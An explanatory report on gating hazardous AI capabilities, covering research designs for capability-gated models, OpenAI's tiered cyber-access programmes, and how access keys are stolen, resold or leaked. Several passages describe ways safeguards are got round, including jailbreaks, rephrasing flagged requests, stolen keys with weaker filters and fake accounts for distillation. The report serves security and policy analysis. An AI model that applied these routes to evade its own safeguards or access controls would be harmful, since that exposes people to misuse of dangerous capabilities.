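In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) extend this to many users with different permissions. They adapted Qwen3-1.7B so that 84 of its matrices each had ten possible ranks, giving $10^{84}$ combinations. A search finds a suitable combination for each user, and the service applies it after checking the user's identity.

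The search used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The goal was to find settings that lowered a model's score on one of these subjects without greatly lowering its scores on ordinary academic subjects. A second goal was to keep perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is when predicting ordinary text, within 10% of its original level.

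### How much of the effect was real?

With so many combinations, a search can find one that happens to fail on the particular questions it uses. Vanagas and colleagues therefore split the questions in half before they started, using one half for the search and the other only for the final results. The accuracies in the last two columns are calculated from their figures for each subject's score above chance.

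| Withheld subject | Fall on questions used in the search (points) | Fall on new questions (points) | Accuracy on new questions, ungated | Accuracy on new questions, gated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 41.6% | 42.6% |

Guessing would score 25%. The biology setting removed less than a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing, a difference that a user denied biology would hardly notice. The cybersecurity setting removed none of the advantage and also exceeded the limit on perplexity. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the chemistry setting raised accuracy on new questions by about four points.

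Results on the search half alone would have made the method look much better. The same could happen with any gate that its developer tunes and tests on the same questions.

### Hiding an answer or removing the ability

A lower score on a multiple-choice test doesn't prove that a model has lost any knowledge. If software shuffled the answer letters after the model had chosen one, the score would drop to around chance, but the model's knowledge would be unchanged. An attacker might still get the answer another way.

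Vanagas and colleagues tested whether the gate removes knowledge or only hides it, using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal state. If the model's accuracy falls but the probe's doesn't, the knowledge is still there but hidden. If both fall together, the gate has removed some of it. They compared the gap between the two drops with the same gap in a model whose answer letters they had shuffled.

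On new questions, the difference was 13% of that comparison value for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that the gates remove ability rather than merely hide it. But the gates had barely reduced the scores, which means little ability had been removed or hidden. Probes at each layer also showed that knowledge of the subjects passed through all the restricted layers and was still readable at the end.

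For chemistry, the probe found the right answer only 34.3% of the time in the ungated model, while the model itself scored 47.8%. The probe could also detect only simple linear patterns, so a more powerful one might find knowledge that it missed.

### Combining restrictions

When a user is denied both biology and chemistry, the system uses the lower of the two restrictions' ranks for each matrix. On new questions, this reduced biology scores by 6.8 points and chemistry scores by 6.9, more than either restriction did alone. But perplexity rose by 18%, and by 37% when the system added the cybersecurity restriction.

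Two restrictions that each seem harmless can do damage together. Suppose the model scores the right answer to an ordinary question higher than any wrong answer by a margin $m$, and each restriction reduces the margin by $\theta$, where $m/2 < \theta < m$. With one restriction the margin is $m - \theta$, which is positive, so the model still answers correctly, but with both it is $m - 2\theta$, which is negative, so the model answers incorrectly. If every question were like this, neither restriction alone would lower the score, but together they would reduce it to zero. A company would therefore have to test each combination it planned to use.

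Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to users who can only send queries, each at their own setting. They leave attacks that adapt to the gate for later work. Users with different settings could still share answers. The design doesn't protect against fine-tuning, and someone with the weights could restore the full rank.

### Scrambling the last step

The design in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* leaves the capability in the model and scrambles the model's internal state just before it becomes words. The software shuffles the numbers in that state, flips some of their signs and applies a few reflections. The right key lets the software reverse these steps. In normal use, the service doesn't run the model for someone without a key and returns a fixed "blocked" marker instead.

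In tests on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the right key unlocked its role for at least 91% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for at most 10%. The tests were very small, with 20 examples for each main task, and did not include a dedicated attempt to break the gate. The software also made the models about 40% slower.

This kind of scrambling destroys no information because every operation is reversible. The paper assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling software. That may be true of a hosted service, but someone with the weights can run the model without the software.

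### Which design holds against which attacker?

The experiments described here did not seriously test any of these four designs against jailbreaks, so the entries for text queries are based on ordinary test questions and on how each design works.

| Design | Text queries | Fine-tuning | Possession of the weights | Model size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Should hold for knowledge that is only in the module | Held about as well as data filtering against a small dataset | Holds only if the company removes the module from the file | 26 million to 5 billion |
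| Tiered language models | Held in ordinary use | Held for invented facts; not tested for skills | Held against partial keys; not tested against a determined search | 180 and 650 million; attacks at 180 million only |
| Nested-rank gating | Barely reduced accuracy on new questions | Does not hold | Does not hold | 0.5 to 1.7 billion; separate settings for each user at 1.7 billion only |
| Hidden-state scrambling | Held in very small tests | Not tested | Does not hold | 1.5 and 3 billion |

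## How do AI companies gate their models today?

OpenAI gates cybersecurity work in the service around its models. It checks who a customer is, then either relaxes the filters on an ordinary model or offers a separate model trained to refuse less. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, only about 40 organisations were getting access in April 2026.

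The benefit of being an approved customer depends on which of these methods a company uses. Relaxing a filter achieves little if the model itself has also been trained to refuse. Withholding a whole model keeps its dangerous abilities from outsiders, but also prevents them from using it for harmless tasks.

### From a pilot to thousands of users

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. The announcement's example of a dual-use request was "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing her own software or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time, to refuse clearly malicious requests, and it used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It conceded that, while it adjusted these safeguards, they might affect honest developers.

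Individuals who passed an automated identity check would now get fewer refusals. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also added more levels of access. The highest came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. This model could also analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps people who study malware. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. That first group did not include US government agencies, although Axios reported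 that OpenAI was discussing access with them.

### What each level changes

By May the programme had three levels, built around GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes them as follows.

| Level | What the customer gets | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The ordinary model with standard safeguards | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | The same model with fewer refusals from the classifiers | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking that a fix works |
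| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A model trained to be more permissive, with stronger identity checks | Authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses |

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A tester asked for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to check that a repair had worked. With ordinary access, the service either flagged the chat or offered a safer alternative, such as a program that finds vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined to run the exploit against a live address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do so.

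The message on the flagged chat suggested rephrasing the request or joining the programme. Rephrasing helps a developer whose request the classifier flagged by mistake, but an attacker can also rephrase a request.

OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The full version, released later, scored 85.6% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gate now restricted access to some extra capability as well as more permissive behaviour, so someone who jailbroke GPT-5.5 would no longer get quite what the gated model offered.

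### Removing a filter compared with retraining the model

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity initiative. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the Daybreak Blue tier removes the system-level filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Daybreak Red tier gives access to models trained for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

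The company tested how often each arrangement would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filter raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training. Even the previous specialist model did not complete more than four in ten requests from vetted researchers, and OpenAI says the researchers had complained about it.

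Blue may still be useful despite these figures, because the test used the kind of request OpenAI intends for Red, while Blue is meant for work such as incident response and code review. OpenAI says the filters were blocking legitimate work of this kind, but its announcement doesn't give a completion rate for it. A dishonest customer with Blue also has to get past only the trained refusals, while someone with ordinary access has to get past the filters too.

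In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a Mac program that reads a browser's protected cookies without triggering the usual permission prompt. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three arrangements refused. A security tester imitating an intruder might need the same program as a thief, so for requests like this OpenAI has to rely on vetting beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

The Next Web pointed to two results in OpenAI's announcement where the more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber was worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench, a test of building difficult exploits, when agents had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when they had 600. A team that mostly finds and reports flaws might therefore gain very little from Red,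 and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

### Astra and the newer models

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still made Astra broadly available, with stronger protections against harmful use.

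OpenAI was more cautious with the specialist version, which it announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that only a small group of vetted customers got it at first. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer, and it planned to do the same with GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

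On its help page, OpenAI set out these rules in late November 2026:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
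| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue therefore no longer loosens the safeguards on the strongest general models unless the customer's organisation also has Red. A defender with only Blue can get fewer refusals by using a weaker model, or use Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. If the November rules applied in that test, Astra may have been running with its standard safeguards despite the Blue access.

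OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release altogether. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This isn't a gate, because no credential gives a customer access. OpenAI released the next version and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### What happens when a customer sends a request

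A customer must pass several checks to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. OpenAI must have approved the organisation for that model and verified its security arrangements. An owner of the organisation must then switch on Daybreak Red for a specific project. Each request must carry that project's API key, come from an approved IP address, and name the model and the access tier.

Users name the tier they want in the request, but OpenAI grants access based on its own records, so this is a service-level gate.

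Reduced refusals are off by default, even for approved users. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user has to switch them on before making a request. An organisation can restrict permission to do this to certain employees or projects, which follows the principle of least privilege.

### What applicants have to show

OpenAI may ask an organisation for evidence of identity and for details of its security expertise, the work it wants to do, and the workspace it plans to use. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Approved users agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

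One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim, announced in April, to use clear, objective criteria and avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access. Unlike an identity check, which a computer can do against a database, this criterion requires somebody to judge how useful an applicant will be. A large security vendor can presumably show its usefulness more easily than a freelancer can.

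OpenAI tightened its login rules in stages. From 1 June 2026, it required individuals with access to its most capable and permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website can't capture and reuse. Organisations could instead confirm that their own company-wide login had this protection. From 1 September, OpenAI required every individual account in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small physical device the user must have to log in. These measures make accounts harder to steal, but they don't screen out dishonest applicants, who can buy a hardware key as easily as anyone else.

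OpenAI's monitoring also depends on how much of its models' use it can see. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't store their requests. In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models for those customers and for developers who use its models through another company's platform. In both cases, OpenAI may know less about who is asking and why.

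Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. A project with zero data retention must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, presumably so that the company can screen requests without keeping them in the usual way. OpenAI lists Daybreak versions of the GPT-5.6 models for Amazon's Bedrock platform, but not GPT-6 Cyber.

### Forty partners or thousands of defenders?

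OpenAI's argument for wide access starts from the claim that attackers will get these tools anyway. At the February launch, OpenAI predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong security skills, some of them open-weight. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says criminal groups will use whatever is available, so the best way to reduce the risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. A short list of partners would leave out many of the hospitals, utilities and small companies that attackers target.

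OpenAI also says that it would be neither practical nor appropriate for the company to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as telling reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

Anthropic chose a narrower release because of the model's strength. On this view, even if most applicants are honest, a few dishonest ones could do a great deal of damage. Some security experts quoted by Axios disagree, saying that many of the flaws AI tools find aren't new or easy to exploit. If they are right, wide access is less dangerous, and giving defenders access is less useful, than the companies suggest.

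A simple calculation shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose that each approved account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to someone who would misuse it (an invented figure), and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such account is

$$
1 - 0.999^{n},
$$

which is about 4% for 40 accounts and over 99% for 5,000. The calculation flatters the short list, since each of Anthropic's 40 partners is an organisation that may have many employees with access. It also treats every vetting process as equally good, when a company can investigate 40 partners much more thoroughly than thousands of applicants.

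The benefit of a longer list is harder to estimate. When a flaw is in widely used software, a few well-placed partners can protect nearly everyone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that GPT-6 Cyber helped it send fixes to millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). None of those users needed access to the model. But a software maker can't fix a water company's badly configured network. The water company needs a capable model itself or has to hire someone who has one.

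In practice, OpenAI's position has always been more restrictive than its slogan. In April, OpenAI said that filters were enough for it to release its general models widely, but that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter control. Access to GPT-6 Cyber starts with a small vetted group, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The companies differ more over the underlying general model. OpenAI made Astra broadly available and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from broad release.

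### Costs to honest users

The most common complaint is about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, not just OpenAI's. According to TechCrunch's reporting, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Attackers can use these models without applying for access or waiting for approval.

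OpenAI has responded by building more permissive models and admitting more people to the existing ones. It also asks approved customers to report clearly defensive requests that its safeguards still block, with the exact message and a brief description of the task. Reporting may help next time, but someone responding to a break-in needs an answer immediately.

Independent researchers have less access than they did in August, when OpenAI said that both Blue and Red were open to approved individuals. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, though OpenAI noted that some might have it as an exception. Since Red is now the only way to get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, a skilled freelancer may have to use an older model while a less skilled employee of an approved company uses the newest.

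Small organisations can also benefit from restricted models through an OpenAI partner programme, which lets approved security companies include Blue or Red access in their products and services. A clinic, for example, could hire one of these companies instead of passing the vetting itself. The clinic would have to pay the company and share details of its security weaknesses, and OpenAI would rely partly on the company to know who the final customer was.

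Access also depends on where people live. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in some countries, so an honest defender there has no legitimate way to prove that she deserves access. OpenAI's preference for formal evidence could cause a milder version of this problem, because people in some places will find it harder to supply documents that a foreign company can verify.

Verified access also links sensitive questions to the user's identity. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring and legal statements from users. A security team's requests may reveal unfixed flaws in its own network, and a log of those requests would be valuable to an attacker. Zero data retention would reduce this exposure, but customers have to arrange it separately. OpenAI has also told customers they can keep opting out of having their Daybreak use included in training data, according to The Vanguard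 USA, which cites CyberScoop's reporting. Opting out keeps their requests out of future training data but doesn't stop OpenAI from monitoring them.

When the programme was still based on GPT-5.5, OpenAI wanted customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. This made setup more awkward for companies that also sold products built on OpenAI's models. Customers can now enable Daybreak for internal projects and selected users within an existing organisation, which avoids some duplicated administration.

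### Evidence that the programmes work

A successful programme should help defenders do more and keep attackers from getting the same help. OpenAI's published evidence is much stronger on helping defenders.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which maintains the browser, classified all of them as high severity. ETV Bharat reports that the model also produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. The Indian Express reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown.

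OpenAI's own staff did this work, so it is better evidence of what the model can do for defenders than of what the programme adds. There are also reports from outside customers, such as the security company SpecterOps. Its chief technology officer told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished some work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. But OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and a comparison between approved and rejected applicants would be more informative.

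Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the reported vulnerabilities. But ETV Bharat says OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that work on other fixes was still in progress. If ETV Bharat is right, at least part of the delay came after the model had found the flaws. Giving more people access could then lengthen the maintainers' queue unless the new users also helped with repairs.

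OpenAI has published results on whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within the limits of a task. In a test that included a tempting service outside the permitted area, the model left the service alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions and 100% of the time with them. The figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber without the instructions was 94.49%. These results show progress on preventing accidents, in which an agent attacks the wrong computer, but they are weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because a dishonest user can describe the victim's computer as permitted.

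Dragos, an industrial security company, tested some of the other safeguards by running permissive Daybreak models in a controlled laboratory. According to Help Net Security, the requests began with exploring a network and progressed to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without permission. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards, which suggests that the tests revealed something worth changing. Dragos was OpenAI's partner, so this was useful outside testing but not a fully independent audit.

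None of these results measures how often dishonest applicants get approved, and that rate can't be inferred from the number of defenders in the programme or the number of bugs they find. In the earlier worked example, the amount of harm a gate prevented compared with open access depended more on this rate than on any other assumption.

The Russian-speaking criminal group mentioned earlier failed to reach an unreleased Anthropic model, which is the closest evidence on whether gating keeps people out. This is encouraging for access limited to a few people, but it is weak evidence about a programme with thousands of members.

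How much gating protects also depends on how much better the restricted model is than the one outsiders can already use. ETV Bharat reports that on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of them and GPT-6 Astra found 32%. If a jailbreak made Astra fully cooperative, an attacker would have about four-fifths of the restricted model's success on that test without applying for access. The gap may be wider on other tasks, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most of them even when Astra doesn't refuse.

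## How do keys leak, and can a leaked key be revoked?

Careful vetting does little good if someone other than the approved customer ends up using the key. Most documented leaks involve ordinary paid accounts rather than verified access programmes, and the thieves usually wanted free computing, not restricted answers. These cases are still useful because people store and send keys for restricted models in much the same ways as ordinary keys.

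### Theft from code, devices and accounts

A program that uses a hosted model normally sends an API key with each request, and developers sometimes leave the key in code they publish. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make illicit content with its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft's investigation found that the thieves had scraped the keys from public websites.

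Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four people, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described a network in which some members built the tools, others sold access and the rest bought it.

Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used stolen keys to get into the service and custom software to get past its safety measures, and made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. Three of the seven buyers listed don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. These claims are allegations rather than court findings.

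The complaint also suggests why a thief might prefer some customers' keys to others. Microsoft gives full control over the content filters only to customers it has approved. It normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but some approved customers can turn this storage off. A thief who stole a key from a customer with both permissions would face weaker filters and leave less evidence. Any verified access programme has a similar problem, because its members' keys unlock more than other people's.

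By 2026 this kind of theft was known as LLMjacking, and stolen access was being resold. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the worst case described in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The attacker was supplying a service that sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google's researchers think the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

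The attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, which can control much more than an AI model. In several incidents, they turned on AI services that the victim had turned off. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default. This limits what a thief can do with an ordinary user's login, but a thief with an administrator's credential might be able to change the setting.

Attackers can also take over an account by stealing an active access token, which shows that a person has already logged in and lets the thief skip the password and any second login step. One group ran a fake portal for AI users and tricked visitors into handing over their tokens. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays reporting by CNBC, says that criminal marketplaces sell compromised accounts for AI services. Some of the theft is now automated. *Hackers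 hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal more credentials.

A customer's key can leak even if the customer never mishandles it. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which manages developers' credentials for several AI providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that affected users found charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. The next day, OpenCode told them to revoke and replace their keys, which they had to do separately with each provider.

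### Sold access and false names

Some account holders pass on their access deliberately. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a South Korean report about brokers who collect Claude accounts through servers abroad and sell access to scholars and engineers in China. In one Beijing office building, 6 of the 30 companies reportedly did this. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to act against such resellers.

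The brokers need a steady supply of accounts, many of them fraudulent from the start. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fake accounts for distillation, which means collecting Claude's answers and training their own models on them. ThePrint and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give figures from Anthropic's later disclosures.

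| Disclosed in 2026 | Laboratory | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| September | Moonshot, May to July | 5,380 | Over 23 million |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |

Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by looking for accounts that behaved alike. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to identify specific researchers at the company. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little because the resellers replaced them, and a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

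Moonshot averaged about 4,300 exchanges per account in the later period, compared with about 670 for the three laboratories together in the first disclosure. This may be because resellers had moved to business accounts, which may have higher limits. DT Next says some resellers now set up front companies outside China, including in the United States, to become business customers of Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. If so, approving organisations instead of individuals wouldn't solve the problem, because an organisation can be fake too.

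The February disclosure also contains the closest thing to public evidence about dishonest applicants to a security programme. Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't say how many false applicants got in. They may have wanted cheap or plentiful access rather than answers withheld from the public, so we can't infer how often someone seeking dangerous answers would succeed.

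### A contractor with access

The best-documented leak from a restricted programme involved Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave some 40 companies and other institutions access to the model Mythos Preview for defensive work. According to Tech Brew (2026), a private group on the chat service Discord got into the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the project.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group of unauthorized users located the model by combining information from an earlier leak with the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic. Two weeks after the incident, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed the first account of it, which relied on documentation and a person familiar with the matter. The group had been using Mythos regularly,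 though reportedly not for cybersecurity, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

The Discord group's access weakens the case that a short list of partners keeps outsiders away. The Russian-speaking criminal group failed to reach an unreleased Anthropic model, but the Discord group could build on one member's legitimate access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access.

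Lindner concluded that China must already have the model too, though the reporting gives no direct evidence that anyone besides the chat group got in. A state agency has more resources than the group, but it may not have had a contractor in the right place.

### Keys in prompts and logs

Customers often send requests through an intermediary, which forwards them to whichever company will run the model most cheaply. Each company along the way can read the prompt unless something prevents it. HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, tested what happens to secrets in those prompts by planting fake ones in nearly two million requests. Each fake secret went into a single request to one provider, so if somebody used it later, Moore could trace the leak.

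UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an Ars Technica account, reports signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. Attackers reused hundreds of the planted cloud keys, some within hours. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* reports that this happened even though the intermediaries and providers claimed not to store customer data.

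Moore also planted secret web addresses in prompts. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the addresses after more than half of the requests sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection. A visit shows that some system processed the prompt in a way the customer might not have expected, but it doesn't prove theft.

People also put real credentials in prompts. According to The Free Press Journal, DeepSeek forwarded some of its customers' conversations to Claude without telling them, and one of these exposed working credentials for a Russian government database to Anthropic. Secrets can also leak through a model's output. For example, Gemini's reasoning summaries revealed the passwords it had refused to disclose.

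SudoLM is particularly exposed to this kind of leak because any intermediary that handles or logs an authorised user's request gets a copy of the key. A separate login check avoids this.

### How many holders before a leak is likely?

Suppose that $n$ people each hold a key, and that each leaks it with probability $p$ in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak follows the same formula as the earlier chance of at least one dishonest account holder:

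$$
1 - (1-p)^n.
$$

The leak rates in this table are invented.

| Holders | Each leaks with probability 0.1% a year | Each leaks with probability 0.5% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 4,000 | 98% | Over 99% |

With 1,000 holders, we would expect one leak a year at the lower rate and five at the higher. For Mythos Preview, the risk depends on how we count holders, as the first and last rows show. Counting each partner as one holder gives a 4% chance of a leak at the lower rate, but if 4,000 employees had access, a leak would be almost certain.

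To keep the annual chance of any leak below 5% with 1,000 holders, a company would need each holder's annual chance of leaking to be below about 1 in 19,500. OpenAI expects to broaden access as its verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring improve. If it doubles the number of holders, it has to roughly halve each holder's leak rate to keep the overall chance the same.

In practice, leaks aren't independent. Suppose all 1,000 holders kept their keys in one tool with a 0.1% chance of a breach each year, and keys could leak in no other way. The annual chance of a leak would fall from 63% to 0.1%, but a breach would expose all 1,000 keys at once, so the expected number of leaked keys would still be one a year. The OpenCode breach was a leak of this kind.

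### Why a shared key is worse

If all 1,000 holders share one key and guard it as carefully as they would their own, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is the same as with personal keys, but the consequences are worse. The company can trace a leaked personal key to its holder and cancel it without affecting anyone else. Moore's experiment relied on the same principle, since he would have learned almost nothing about who had leaked a secret if he had repeated the same one in two million requests.

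With a shared key, the company knows only that one of 1,000 people probably leaked it. It can't tell the thief's requests from a member's by looking at the key. Cancelling the key cuts off every honest member until a new one arrives, so the company may hesitate to act on weak evidence. At the lower leak rate, if the company never changes the key, the chance that it has leaked is 63% after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three.

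People who leave the programme still know a shared key. If the programme has 1,000 members, and 200 leave and 200 join each year, then after five years 2,000 people will know the key, half of whom should no longer have access. If each member has a personal key instead, the company can cancel it on the day they leave.

### Revocation by design

| Type of key | How the company revokes it | Effect on honest users |
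|---|---|---|
| Account role or personal API key | Changes a record in its own software | Affects only the owner |
| Prompt key trained into a hosted model | Retrains the model with a new key and replaces the old version | Everyone who shared the old key needs the new one |
| Key to weights that people have downloaded | Can't revoke it for existing copies | Can protect only later versions |

#### Accounts

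A service can withdraw an account's role immediately if it checks its records at every request. If it instead accepts login tokens until they expire, it must also cancel the tokens or wait for them to expire. The longer delay is usually before anyone notices the theft. In Google's worst case, the attacker averaged more than 62,000 calls an hour, so even a few hours' delay was expensive.

A thief can also prepare for revocation. Some of the attackers in Google's cases created extra accounts in the victim's systems, so cancelling the original key wouldn't have ended their access. According to CyberScoop's coverage of Anthropic's September threat report, one intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. In another breach, attackers collected more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.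 A victim who responds the next day may have many credentials to replace.

Revoking keys interrupts the resale market. The $60 service announced several outages, probably because victims had cancelled their keys. But it evidently came back each time, which suggests it had other keys.

#### Keys trained into a model

Liu and colleagues list SudoLM's fixed key as a limitation because some settings require credentials to change often. They also warn that a leaked key could lead to misuse of the restricted knowledge. To change the key, a developer could take a copy of the model saved before the key training and train it with a new key. This needs only several thousand examples, so it should take little computation compared with training the original model. The developer would still have to repeat the tests and distribute the new key to every user.

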